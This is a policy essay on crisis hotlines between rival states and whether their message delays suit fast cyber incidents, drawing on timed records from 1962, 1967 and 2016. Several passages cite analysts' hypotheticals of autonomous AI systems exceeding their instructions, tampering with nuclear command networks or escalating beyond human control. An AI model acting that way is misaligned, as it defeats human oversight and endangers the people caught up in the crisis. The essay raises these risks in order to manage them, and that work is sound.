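# Crisis hotlines between states and the speed of cyber attacks

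## The channels, the attacks and the question of time

Crisis hotlines are direct links that let one rival government explain an alarming event before the other responds with force. The United States and the Soviet Union opened the best-known one in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, during which official messages had taken hours to arrive. Other pairs of states have since set up their own lines, and governments have added notification centres and agreed formats for diplomatic messages. Some analysts now doubt that these arrangements suit cyber attacks, because an attack on computer networks can end, and the government under attack can choose its response, before anyone in that government has read a message about it.

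If an AI system tampered with a state's nuclear command network or mounted a military operation in cyberspace, American or Chinese leaders might have only minutes to judge whether their rival had ordered an attack, according to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times. The report draws on two papers published together as Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, one by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and one by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. Jiang warned that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. An earlier Lawfare article, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, described how war at machine speed, which some Western experts call "hyperwar", might slip out of human control.

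None of this is a measurement. The "minutes" come from a hypothetical case at the most dangerous end of the range, and a break-in at a ministry's mail server might not put anyone under the same pressure. Jiang also proposes a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, which would be of little use if people had no time to read and think. The disagreement is therefore about the length of several intervals, each of which can be estimated separately.

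### The channels and the people who run them

A crisis channel is any arrangement kept ready so that two governments can reach each other in an emergency. A leader hotline is the narrowest kind: a dedicated link between heads of state or government. The link between Washington and Moscow carries text and has never been the red telephone shown in films, because its founders feared that a listener might misinterpret speech. Each leader writes in his own language, and the receiving side translates. Military crews run the American end from the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. In the late 1980s, each eight-hour shift had a non-commissioned officer to look after the equipment and a commissioned officer fluent in Russian. The crews send test texts around the clock, but a message about a crisis has to come from the leadership. The hotline that Washington and Beijing agreed to in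 1998 is a telephone line, so it works only if someone at the other end answers.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC), since renamed the National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, handles more routine traffic. This US State Department office opened in 1988, and its Russian counterpart is in the Ministry of Defence in Moscow. According to the U.S. State Department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*, a web page archived in December 2020, watch officers staff the centre at all hours and translate and transmit notifications in six languages. Their partners are Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Kazakhstan, the members of the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe, and the secretariats of two agreements on chemical weapons and ballistic missiles, but not China. Officials elsewhere in the government decide whether to send a message. In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to use the same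 links for formal inquiries about cybersecurity incidents of national concern, so the two states already have a cyber channel, at least formally.

A notification is a formal message telling another state about an event or a planned activity, usually in an agreed format. The NRRC carries many of them. Others go through ordinary diplomacy, in which a foreign ministry drafts the text, an embassy delivers it, and the diplomats at both ends act on instructions. Treaties oblige states to send some notifications, such as those on nuclear forces. Others are confidence-building measures, which Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, defines as voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and help them communicate. She counts the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to form in September 2026 among these measures.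 This classification affects timing because, where no rule compels a government to report an event, somebody must first decide to report it.

### Why a cyber event is easy to misread

Suppose technicians at an electricity company find unfamiliar code on the computers that control its substations. The intruder may be a spy who wants the network plans or a saboteur who intends to cut the power later. Both begin by gaining access and keeping it, so a defender who discovers the access before the intruder uses it often cannot tell whether it was meant for spying or sabotage.

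The code may also be there by accident. A worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help, can spread well beyond the network its makers intended. An AI-driven operation, in which an AI system chooses and carries out most of the steps of an intrusion, can also put code where nobody meant it to go. According to The Straits Times, Sisson is concerned that an autonomous system could malfunction or exceed its instructions while the affected country struggles to tell whether its rival had ordered the action.

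Finally, the intruder may be neither of the two governments. Criminals and third states can work through computers on a rival's territory, and an outsider can take control of a system the rival owns, a kind of compromise that Sisson also includes among her cases. Investigators may then trace the attack to the correct machine but blame the wrong party.

Defensive measures can add to the confusion. An automated response is an action that software takes under preset rules, without a new human decision. Jiang describes a case in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes this for an attack and retaliates before finding out what happened. Each side could then sincerely believe that the other had moved first.

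Chinese analysts make much the same argument. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) warns that a false warning, a misclassification or an unintended AI-enabled cyber action could easily pass for deliberate hostility, and that distrustful governments may have limited time and information to tell a technical failure from an attack. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains the same warning, and Xiao's chapter adds that malfunction, unintended escalation and deliberate attack may become harder to separate as AI systems grow more autonomous and opaque.

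This agreement between Chinese and American writers deserves some weight, but less than their number would suggest, because their views may not be independent. Xiao is deputy director of the Tsinghua University centre that has run a dialogue on AI and security with Brookings since 2019, and both Sisson and Jiang took part in it. The writers' arguments also show only that misreading is plausible. They include no estimate of how often governments misread cyber events and no case in which a government retaliated by mistake.

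### Three different times

"Speed" can refer to three quite different quantities here, and the claim about hotlines becomes hard to test if they run together.

Channel time is the time between one side noticing an event and the other side's decision-maker reading a message about it. Transmission is only part of it, since people must also work out what they have seen, get permission to communicate, and deliver the message to the right reader.

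Spread time is the time from an attack's release until most of its damage is done. It depends on the attack and the networks it reaches. It may be very short for a worm and much longer for an intruder who moves carefully from one machine to the next.

The decision window is the time a government has, or believes it has, before it must choose a response. The belief matters as much as the actual time, because leaders who think their command network is about to fail may act within minutes, even if it would have held for a week. If they took the same evidence to mean that only a tax office was damaged, they might take a month to decide.

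A hotline message has to arrive within the decision window. It has to arrive within the spread time only if it is meant to help the other side limit the damage, for example by naming the server that controls the attack. A worm could wreck thousands of computers in a quarter of an hour, and a message could still be useful that evening if the victim's government had not yet decided whom to blame and what to do. The pessimistic argument therefore depends on a link between fast damage and a fast decision. There are at least two possible links, though neither follows from the speed of the code alone. The victim may fear that a second attack will remove its ability to respond, or it may have handed the response to software, in which case the decision window for that particular action is close to zero.

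### The test

Channel time has six stages: noticing, authorising, drafting, sending, translating and reaching the decision-maker. For convenience, we can group them into four terms.

| Term | Stages | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| t_notice | Noticing | Someone sees the event, and word of it reaches an official who recognises that another government may need to hear |
| t_authorise | Authorising | A person with the right to speak for the government agrees to send a message |
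| t_send | Drafting and sending | Officials settle the wording and operators transmit the text |
| t_read | Translating and reaching the decision-maker | The receiving side translates the text, passes it upward, and the decision-maker reads it |

With t_decide for the length of the decision window, a message can affect a decision only if

t_notice + t_authorise + t_send + t_read < t_decide

Both sides of the inequality should start from the first alarm in either country. If the victim sees the trouble first, t_notice includes the delay until the sending government finds out. If the sender sees it first (for example, when an operator realises that a tool has escaped), the sender gains time, because the other government's window has not yet begun to close. The full length of each stage can be added only when the stages follow one another. If stages overlap, as when an official drafts a text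 while waiting for permission, each term should include only the delay it adds.

Satisfying the inequality is necessary but not sufficient, because a message that arrives in time may still fail to convince. Even a government that had planned the attack would have reason to call it an accident, and Lonergan points out that the proposed US–China channel has no means of verification.

A better cable or a faster computer shortens only the transmission part of t_send, and the longer delays may well come before it. Governments may, for example, be slow to notice an incident. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which much of the knowledge about advanced AI systems sits in companies and universities, while the authority to manage a national crisis sits with governments. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group says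 each government would first need a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Without the reporting system, the officials who staff a channel may be among the last to learn of an incident.

Authorising can take even longer. Carla Freeman of the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies, quoted in The Straits Times, argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate with the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". This is an expert's judgement about one bureaucracy, not a timed record. If she is roughly right and t_authorise is two days, cutting t_send from an hour to a second shortens the total by only about two per cent.

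### Reassurance and inquiry

Much depends on the purpose of the message. A one-way reassurance passes through the stages only once because the sender needs no reply. The Lawfare article gives the example of an American autonomous system that malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. The US military wants the Chinese armed forces to know that the machine's behavior is unintended. The channel can do no more than get the text to the right reader in time.

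A question with an answer passes through the stages twice. The government under attack asks whether the other side was responsible, and the other side has to reply:

(t_notice + t_authorise + t_send + t_read) for the question + (t_notice + t_authorise + t_send + t_read) for the answer < t_decide

In a hypothetical case where each term takes fifteen minutes in each direction, a reassurance would take one hour and an exchange two hours. A ninety-minute decision window would then leave time for the reassurance but not for the exchange.

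In practice the two passes are unlikely to take the same time. The government that asks has usually seen the damage already, so its first stage is short. The government that answers may have to search its own armed forces, intelligence agencies and contractors before it knows whether the operation was theirs, and that search counts toward t_notice on the return pass. It may also choose not to answer. American officials may have learned from the Soviet link to expect a swift reply to a hotline message, but, according to an article in War on the Rocks, Beijing evidently sees the matter differently. An inquiry therefore depends on the speed and goodwill of the government under suspicion, whereas a reassurance depends on the sender's own speed and on someone at the far end to receive it.

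Even a reassurance can be slow if the sender insists on knowing the cause first. Jiang suggests that a state could use a hotline to say that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. A government has to find out what happened before it can call an event accidental or unauthorised, but it can say the event is under investigation once someone has noticed it and has permission to say so. A short message saying only this, without admitting or denying anything, is a holding message. It gives the recipient less information, but it can be sent hours or days before the explanation is ready.

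## How long a message takes on a working line

The best evidence on how long messages take comes from the two dedicated links between Washington and Moscow, the leader hotline and the line between the risk reduction centres. Hotline operators stamped their messages with the hour and minute, and the US government has declassified the stamps from one war. The recorded times are probably shorter than is typical for crisis channels, because in these cases the equipment worked and someone at the other end read the message.

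### The letter of October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, an official message between Moscow and Washington typically took about six hours. The most important one, a letter of about 3,000 words that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent President Kennedy on 26 October with a first offer of a settlement, took nearly twice as long. According to the heading of the *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), a messenger brought it to the US embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. local time, and the embassy dated its telegram 7 p.m. A note on another copy, *Khrushchev to Kennedy*, gives 9:15 p.m. as the time the text went on to the White House.

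Washington was seven hours behind Moscow, so the letter reached the White House about eleven and a half hours after it arrived at the embassy. The embassy dated its telegram a little over two hours after the letter arrived. Encoding, transmitting and decoding the text and passing it on took the other nine hours or so.

The *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter* (1962) is marked 8:05 p.m. the next day, nearly 23 hours after the White House had received the offer. In the meantime, a tougher message had arrived from Moscow, demanding that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Because delivery was slow, Kennedy's advisers were answering a position that the Soviet leadership had apparently already changed. But a faster cable would not have shortened those 23 hours, since they came after delivery, while the Americans were deciding what to say.

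For a few days, Kennedy and Khrushchev could reach each other faster by publishing their messages than by telegraph, though this let the whole world read them. Kennedy's staff gave his reply of 27 October to the Soviet embassy in Washington and the press as well as the telegraph office. On 28 October Kennedy answered a message that Khrushchev had broadcast, "even though the official text has not yet reached me", as he wrote in the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962). The White House released that answer at 4:35 p.m., and the telegram to Moscow is timed at 5:03.

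### From teletype to e-mail

The two governments signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963 and opened the link on 30 August. It used teletype machines, which print out text typed at the other end of a telegraph circuit. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a radio link through Tangier served as a backup. Each side supplied the other with tapes of random key for encryption, so neither had to reveal its better ciphers. The cable was easy to damage. A bulldozer driver cut it near Copenhagen, and a Finnish farmer once ploughed it up.

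In 1971 Washington and Moscow agreed to add satellite circuits to the hotline. They also agreed for the first time on when to use it. Each would immediately notify the other of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a nuclear weapon that could raise the risk of war. This rule may have mattered more than the satellites, because officials no longer had to decide whether to report such an incident.

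The hotline's operators added fax machines in 1986 and shut down the teletype circuits two years later, once the new equipment had proved reliable. Both years therefore make sense as dates for the change to fax. A White House statement that the Los Angeles Times carried in *The Nation* (1988) gives 1986, while *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), a technical history, gives 1988. Since January 2008 the hotline has been a secure computer link. The operators use chat to coordinate their work and e-mail for the messages, and transmission is nearly instantaneous.

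In the 1980s the Americans sent a test message every even hour and the Soviets sent one every odd hour. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that both sides avoided anything political. The Pentagon once sent the rules of golf, which tested the Soviet translators as well as the machines. The hourly tests were still running when the U.S. Army published *Hotline, now 50 years old, continues to promote dialog with Russians*.

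The hotline's founders chose text over a telephone, which would have been faster, partly because speech could be misunderstood. According to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017), they also feared hasty decisions and emotional outbursts, and text would give each leader time to think about what he had read and what he was about to send. Some of the hotline's delay is therefore deliberate, and anyone proposing to remove it has to explain how leaders would still get time to think.

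The American crew had a faster procedure for emergencies. Under the rules in force in 1988, the officers at the Pentagon translated an incoming message and sent both the Russian and the English text to the White House Situation Room. If the message pointed to an imminent disaster, such as an accidental nuclear strike, they telephoned the gist to the duty officer there, who would brief the president before the formal translation was ready. This shortens t_read, but only if the officer on shift recognises the urgency. An officer trained on missiles would see that a report of an accidental launch was urgent however it was worded, but might not see an emergency in a note that a piece of software has begun to connect to unfamiliar servers.

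Complaints that the hotline is too slow for modern weapons also predate cyber attacks. *Beyond the Hotline*, an article from the mid-1980s, called the hotline a crude device and warned that falling missile flight times were leaving leaders less and less time to respond.

### The stamps of June 1967

The hotline carried its first substantive message on 5 June 1967, the day the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours began. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent it at 7:47 a.m. Washington time, according to *Original hotline message, Kosygin to LBJ, 6/5/67, 7.47 AM*, and the State Department's *Editorial Note* records its arrival at 7:59. President Lyndon Johnson approved his reply at 8:47. According to a notation on his *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (1967), the operators sent it at 8:57 and Moscow received it at 8:59, 72 minutes after Kosygin sent his message.

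Conditions were close to ideal, because an aide had woken Johnson at about 4:30 a.m. with news of the war, and he was awake and talking to his advisers long before the message came. Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow, was in Washington that week. He recalled in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* that the Russians still wanted the President physically at the American end before they began, and asked more than once when he would be there.

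Declassified notes in the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* allow later exchanges to be broken into stages. The table covers five rounds in which Kosygin wrote and Johnson replied. Each figure is the number of minutes between one time stamp and the next.

| Soviet message sent (Washington time) | Transmission to the Pentagon | Translation and delivery to the President | President's reading to approval of a reply | Approval to transmission | Total |
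|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June, 6:07 p.m. | 3 | 5 | 90 | 38 | 136 |
| 7 June, 8:18 a.m. | 5 | 11 | 146 | 18 | 180 |
| 10 June, 8:48 a.m. | 4 | 13 | 25 | 9 | 51 |
| 10 June, 9:44 a.m. | 8 | 13 | 45 | 8 | 74 |
| 10 June, 11:31 a.m. | 3 | 9 | 11 | 4 | 27 |
| All five | 23 | 51 | 317 | 77 | 468 |

Transmission from Moscow took 23 of the 468 minutes, or about five per cent. Reading, discussing, drafting and approving took more than two thirds. Some of that time went to the president's other business, and nobody seems to have been in a great hurry on 7 June. When the danger rose on 10 June, the same people produced one reply in 25 minutes and a later one in 11.

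To save time, an officer first made a sight translation, a quick rendering straight from the Russian text, for the President to read. The official translation came later, sometimes much later. On 8 June, the President received a sight translation at 10:31 a.m. and the official translation was ready at 12:35 p.m., according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, a reprint of the State Department's records. Johnson sent his next message to Kosygin between those times.

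A rough translation is risky when one word can change a crisis. On the morning of 10 June, Kosygin warned that the Soviet Union would take steps, "including military", unless Israel stopped its attack on Syria. Richard Helms, then director of the CIA, confirmed in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* that Thompson had checked the Russian text to make sure the words were there, which was possible because the message was in writing. Written messages could still cause misunderstandings. Thompson also recalled that the American operators had asked Moscow on 5 June how to address the premier and had been told "Comrade Kosygin", a form of address that made the Russians wonder whether the President was mocking them.

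The exchange on 10 June is a rare historical test of whether a message can arrive before a decision has to be made. Kosygin demanded that Israel stop within the "next few hours" and threatened independent action that might lead to a clash between the superpowers. His message reached the President 17 minutes after transmission, and Johnson's calm reply left Washington 34 minutes later. The two men exchanged six messages in three hours and eleven minutes, and by the end the fighting on the Syrian front was dying down. A text link, a rough translation and a committee of advisers were quick enough for a deadline of several hours, but the first message and reply took 51 minutes, which would have been too slow for a deadline of half an hour.

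Even at this pace, a message was not always a reply to the one before it. Johnson's operators sent his first reply at 9:39, and Kosygin's second message left Moscow at 9:44. Five minutes seems too short for Soviet translators to deliver the reply and Kosygin to compose an answer, so the two messages probably crossed. Johnson also could not learn from the hotline whether Kosygin was right about the Israeli advance. Helms tried to find out through friendly countries that still had embassies in Damascus. The Americans eventually learned from televised proceedings at the United Nations that Israel regarded the ceasefire as in effect.

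On 6 June the delay was on the Soviet side. Johnson wrote that morning to urge a ceasefire, and Kosygin did not answer for more than eight hours, during which the Soviet ambassador at the United Nations agreed to a simpler resolution than the one Moscow wanted. Simon and Simon blame much of this on the slow Soviet bureaucracy. By their reconstruction, an earlier Soviet message that day was sent about ten hours after the leadership decided on it. They also argue that a fast hotline loses much of its value if ordinary diplomacy cannot keep up, because leaders then act before fuller information arrives through slower channels. On 10 June a Soviet intelligence officer sounded out an American official over lunch about a possible Soviet intervention, but the exchange between the leaders had already moved on.

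The most successful message of the war needed no reply. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American ship in the Mediterranean, and the United States sent aircraft towards it. Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin about the attack and the aircraft, so that Moscow would not mistake the flights for an American intervention. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Sessions*, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told senators the next day that the Americans had thought at the time that Egypt was the likely attacker. Johnson's message was useful even though the Americans did not yet know who had hit the ship, because it explained what their forces were doing.

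The message was also going out of date as the operators sent it. It is timed at 11:00 a.m., but according to State Department records, the fleet commander had ordered his carriers to "Recall all strikes" at 10:40 Washington time. The twenty-minute lag did no harm, but it might have if Moscow had been tracking the aircraft and comparing their movements with the text.

These times all come from a single crisis, and the time stamps mostly record American handling. Simon and Simon note that the 1967 correspondence is the only set of hotline messages that scholars can readily obtain, so nobody can draw up a similar table for the 1973 war or for any exchange since the change to e-mail. The messages were also short, which is partly why they moved faster than those in the missile crisis. The Soviet ones averaged 99 words in Russian, about a thirtieth of the length of Khrushchev's letter in 1962.

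### The watch centre at the State Department

On the line between the risk reduction centres, by contrast, most messages don't need a president's approval because treaty notifications are in effect authorised in advance, according to Gottemoeller and Zhukov's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (2023). Watch officers translate each message as it arrives and pass it straight to the agencies concerned. They also test the line to Moscow every two hours, with a person at each end.

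*Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia* (Hammer, 2023) describes a handful of officers working in a windowless room on the fifth floor of the State Department. The centre had two back-up sites and was connected to Russia by both satellite and undersea cable. It was experimenting with machine translation in case it needed more languages than it could staff around the clock.

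It is not known how many minutes this process takes. Gottemoeller, a former US under secretary of state for arms control, and her co-author call the exchange virtually real-time, but also suggest measuring how quickly routine messages are translated and passed on. The centre's reputation for speed therefore rests on its procedures and on accounts from people who know it well.

The centre sent its best-known message on 11 September 2001, after the terrorist attacks on New York and Washington. The United States had raised its forces to DEFCON 3, the middle of five levels of military readiness. The Russians might have taken this as a move against them, and the crash at the Pentagon had cut the usual military link to Moscow. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage told the centre to send its Russian counterpart a short text, which announced the new alert level and added, "This is not directed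 at Russia, this is due to current emergency situations."

The State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012) classes this as a goodwill message, one that no agreement requires. The channel time is much shorter when a government is explaining its own deliberate act, as it was here. The Americans had nothing to detect or investigate, and one senior official could approve the two sentences. Gottemoeller and Zhukov present the episode as a success and point out that President Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President Bush that day. The message may have reassured him, but he might have called anyway. No published account gives the interval between the change of alert level and the text's arrival in Moscow, so the case does not show how quickly a reassurance can arrive.

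The public evidence also does not establish whether the hotline and the centres' link still work in 2026, because the statements available are almost three years old. In October 2023 Gottemoeller and Zhukov reported that the centres were exchanging test messages several times a day, and they quoted Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, as saying that both sides periodically tested all such channels. Two months later a State Department official told Hammer that daily contact had continued unabated. By then Russia had suspended New START, the treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, and officials expected Russian notifications to fall below a tenth of their 2019 level. Both governments had kept the line open after most of its traffic had gone, which suggests that they valued it for its own sake.

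### The cyber channels of 2013 and the warnings of 2016

In June 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed on three measures for incidents involving computers and networks. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence lists them in *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, its report on the US government's response to Russian interference:

- a channel for sharing information between the two countries' computer emergency response teams, the specialists who deal with attacks on networks;
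- permission to use the existing link between the risk reduction centres;
- a direct line between senior White House and Kremlin officials, for managing dangerous situations that arise from such events.

Together they gave technicians, watch officers and political advisers someone to contact at their own level. In theory this shortens the route a message takes inside each government, because a technical question does not have to go up to a president and back down.

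The Americans first used what the committee calls the "cyber hotline" three years after it was set up. By then Russian military intelligence had broken into the computers of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the governing body of the Democratic Party, and stolen documents were appearing online. The Obama administration warned Russia directly at least five times before the November 2016 election.

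| Warning | Route | Time to the Russian answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary of State Kerry to Foreign Minister Lavrov, date withheld | During a meeting already planned | Withheld | Withheld |
| CIA Director Brennan to the head of Russia's security service, 4 August | Scheduled telephone call | Same call | Denial |
| Obama to Putin, 5 September | In person, at a summit in China | Same meeting | Denial |
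| Obama to Putin, 7 October | Written message, handed to the Russian ambassador | About a week | Denial, with a reminder that Russia was a nuclear power |
| US government to Russian government, undated | Cyber hotline | Not public | Denial, with a claim that Russia had suffered similar attacks |

Each side sent four messages over the cyber hotline in this exchange, and only three of the eight were substantive. The first American message referred to a public statement US agencies issued on 7 October, so it cannot have gone out before then, and many accounts date it to 31 October. Censors have blacked out part of its text. The Americans later sent further technical details, and Moscow denied any connection with the activity. The committee obtained the messages from the State Department, which runs the risk reduction centre, so they probably travelled over the centre's link. No one has published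 the time between a message and its answer, so we can learn almost nothing about the speed of a US–Russian cyber channel from its only recorded use in a major dispute.

Susan Rice, then Obama's national security adviser, told the committee that she saw using the cyber hotline as an answer to a frequent Russian complaint that Washington was not using the standard official channels, rather than as a way of raising the pressure. In the Americans' view, Obama had already delivered the warning to Putin in September, and the hotline was a way of putting it on record.

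The week Putin took to reply is the most striking interval in the table. The written warning went from Rice to the Russian ambassador, Sergey Kislyak, and then to the Kremlin, and the reply came back the same way. Even allowing for translation and travel, Russia must have chosen to take most of that week. The face-to-face warnings support this reading, since Brennan and Obama each got a denial on the spot. The written reply later repeated that denial, and a faster channel would have delivered it sooner.

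The longer delay was on the American side. FBI agents had approached DNC staff many times during 2015 and 2016, yet most senior officials told the committee that they first heard of the intrusion from the Washington Post on 14 June 2016. They took it for ordinary espionage and saw nothing to raise with Moscow. Brennan's call came 51 days after the newspaper report, Obama's conversation with Putin 83 days after, and the written warning 115 days after. Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson said the administration still had not decided on 1 October whether to blame Russia publicly or who should do so. Michael Daniel, the White House's cybersecurity coordinator, said the intelligence agencies often took a long time to agree on how confident they were.

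US officials held back on purpose during these months because they feared looking partisan before an election, damaging public confidence in the vote and provoking the Russians further. The delay is therefore not evidence that the US government is incapable of warning another state quickly. Officials left punishment until after the vote and imposed sanctions in December. Nobody in Washington believed that the next hour would be decisive. The episode does show how long noticing and authorising can take when an intrusion looks like spying and there is no deadline for a decision.

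It is also uncertain whether the warnings worked. Senior officials told the committee that Russia did little or nothing more after receiving them. The committee, which had more evidence, found that Russian cyber activity continued through Election Day and concluded only that the warnings "may or may not have tempered" it.

### Which stages have become shorter

Technology has almost eliminated the delay in transmission, so there is little time left to save there. In 1962, encoding, sending, decoding and passing on the telegram took about nine hours. A short text took a few minutes in 1967 and has taken almost no time since 2008. If all five of the 1967 messages in the table had reached the Pentagon instantly, the rounds would have taken 445 minutes instead of 468. E-mail would also have cut some of the 77 minutes between the President's approval and transmission, since part of that time was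 presumably spent on clerical work. Even without any of those 77 minutes, the rounds would still have taken more than six hours.

Translation has become faster mainly through changes in working practice. In 1967, officers gave the President a sight translation, which saved more time than any new machine could have saved afterwards. Machine translation could trim the few remaining minutes, but a fluent speaker would still need to check a phrase like "including military" before the President acted on it. The time needed to reach the decision-maker depends on where he is. Johnson was usually in or near the Situation Room, but a president who is asleep or on an aircraft might take longer to reach.

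New equipment has done little to speed up authorisation. The clearest improvement has come from rules that governments agreed in advance, such as the 1971 duty to report nuclear accidents and the treaty notifications that watch officers send without asking a minister. In 2022 the US centre exchanged 2,073 notifications under New START. Between 2017 and 2022 it handled only 26 cyber notifications with Russia and European partners combined. The 2013 agreement allowed officials to use the link for cyber incidents, but each government still had to decide case by case whether to send a message.

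## Notifications that go astray and calls nobody answers

The quick exchanges of 1967 depended on willing people at both ends of the line. Even when the equipment works, a message can reach a government but not the officials who need it, or leaders can decide not to take a call. A faster connection does not shorten these delays.

### The rocket that Norway had announced

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. The rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII, was larger than those Norway usually fired from the site and flew much higher. The Norwegian government had told Russia's Foreign Ministry about the launch weeks in advance.

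The announcement never reached the crews of Russia's early-warning radars. They saw a fast object climbing from the Norwegian Sea on a path like that of a missile from an American submarine. Even a lone missile could be the start of an attack, because an attacker might first set off a single nuclear explosion high above Russia to blind the radars. The crews raised the alarm, and officers activated the briefcase that connects the Russian president with his nuclear commanders. Within minutes the Russians could see that the rocket was heading away from their territory. It came down near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time.

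Specialists still disagree about how dangerous those minutes were. Some doubt that Yeltsin came close to ordering a launch, and he had reasons to want to appear in command during an unpopular war in Chechnya. But the notification failed regardless of how alarmed he was. Norway had noticed, authorised, drafted and sent its message several weeks in advance, and the delay was all in t_read, on the receiving side.

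States usually send diplomatic notes to a neighbour's foreign ministry, but in Norway's case the people who would raise the alarm worked for the armed forces. The risk reduction centres avoid part of this problem, since the Russian one belongs to the Ministry of Defence. It is harder to know where to send a warning about a cyber incident. Norway's notice had to reach only a few radar stations, but a warning about a runaway program would have to reach whoever was likely to see the program first, perhaps engineers at an electricity company who have never dealt with the foreign ministry.

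### Calls between Washington and Beijing

Chinese officials have several times known that the Americans were trying to reach them and let them wait, whereas nobody in Moscow chose to ignore Norway's letter. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) traces this Chinese record back to the late 1990s. A lack of equipment does not explain it. The presidential telephone link dates from 1998, the defence ministries agreed on another in 2008 and added video in 2015, and a hotline on cybercrime and related issues followed in 2016.

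| Event | American attempt to make contact | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | President Clinton calls President Jiang Zemin | Jiang refuses the call for several days |
| Collision between a US Navy EP-3 intelligence aircraft and a Chinese fighter, 2001 | The US ambassador calls the Foreign Ministry in Beijing | The ministry answers after 12 hours |
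| Chinese seizure of a US underwater drone, 2016 | Radio messages ask the Chinese ship to return it | The ship acknowledges them, then ignores them |
| Chinese fear of an American attack before the US election, autumn 2020 | General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, calls his counterpart | The counterpart takes the call, and Milley reassures him |
| Visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, 2022 | Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin try their counterparts | Neither gets through |
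| US shooting-down of a Chinese balloon, February 2023 | Austin calls Defence Minister Wei Fenghe on the defence link | Wei refuses the call |

Only some of these attempts used a dedicated hotline. The ambassador's call in 2001 went through ordinary diplomatic channels, and the 2016 messages were sent by ship's radio while the defence link apparently went unused. This makes the record more worrying in one respect, because the same reluctance appeared at every level, from a ship's crew to the president.

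A call on the defence link goes first, under the 2008 agreement, to a telecommunications office in Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing, whose staff may choose whether to forward it to the Defence Ministry or to military headquarters. Kurt Campbell, then the White House coordinator for Asia, said in 2021 that the line had "just rung in an empty room for hours upon hours" the couple of times Americans had used it.

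The list is short, however, and it probably exaggerates the failures. It covers 24 years and comes mostly from American accounts, and a promptly answered call is less likely to make the news than an unanswered one. None of the refusals led to fighting. After the Belgrade bombing, for instance, neither government had to make an irreversible decision that afternoon, so a delay of several days was insulting and risky but still shorter than the time available to decide. The record is better evidence of how long Chinese leaders may stay silent when a decision can wait than of what they would do if they believed an attack was minutes away.

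If Austin's call about the balloon had gone through, it might have limited the aftermath, but it could hardly have prevented the confrontation. He rang after the balloon had crossed the United States and American forces had shot it down, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken had already put off his planned trip to Beijing because of the row. RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, argued instead that a quick call could have solved the affair.

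### Why Beijing may not answer

One of Freeman and McFarland's explanations is organisational. American officers some way down the chain of command may have the authority to make decisions as events unfold. In the Chinese system, instructions travel down more readily than information travels up, and junior officials who speak directly to a foreign government risk accusations of foreign influence. A duty officer who does not answer the telephone may be doing what is expected of him. Freeman therefore expects Beijing to take days to reply.

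Their other explanation is strategic. American warships and aircraft regularly operate close to China's coast, and Beijing wants them to stop. An agreed way to talk after a collision makes those patrols less dangerous for the Americans and, as Chinese leaders see it, encourages more of them. The article's title comes from this complaint that hotlines are "seatbelts for speeders". Leaving the Americans unsure how an accident would end gives them a reason to keep their distance.

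China's position is coherent, whatever its risks. The United States also tries to influence rivals by leaving them uncertain about how it will respond, and a state that objects to an activity has little reason to help make it routine. Chinese officials add that crisis channels deal with symptoms, while stability depends on the relationship as a whole, and above all on whether Washington accepts the legitimacy of China's political system and respects what Beijing calls its core interests.

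Two Chinese scholars whom Freeman and McFarland cite link the reluctance to military weakness. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that Washington and Moscow were roughly balanced, while Washington and Beijing are not, so China cannot risk being as open as the United States. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says that Beijing prioritizes building and concealing its ability to retaliate over reassurance and risk reduction. Some of the information a weaker power could share to calm a rival might also help that rival plan an attack.

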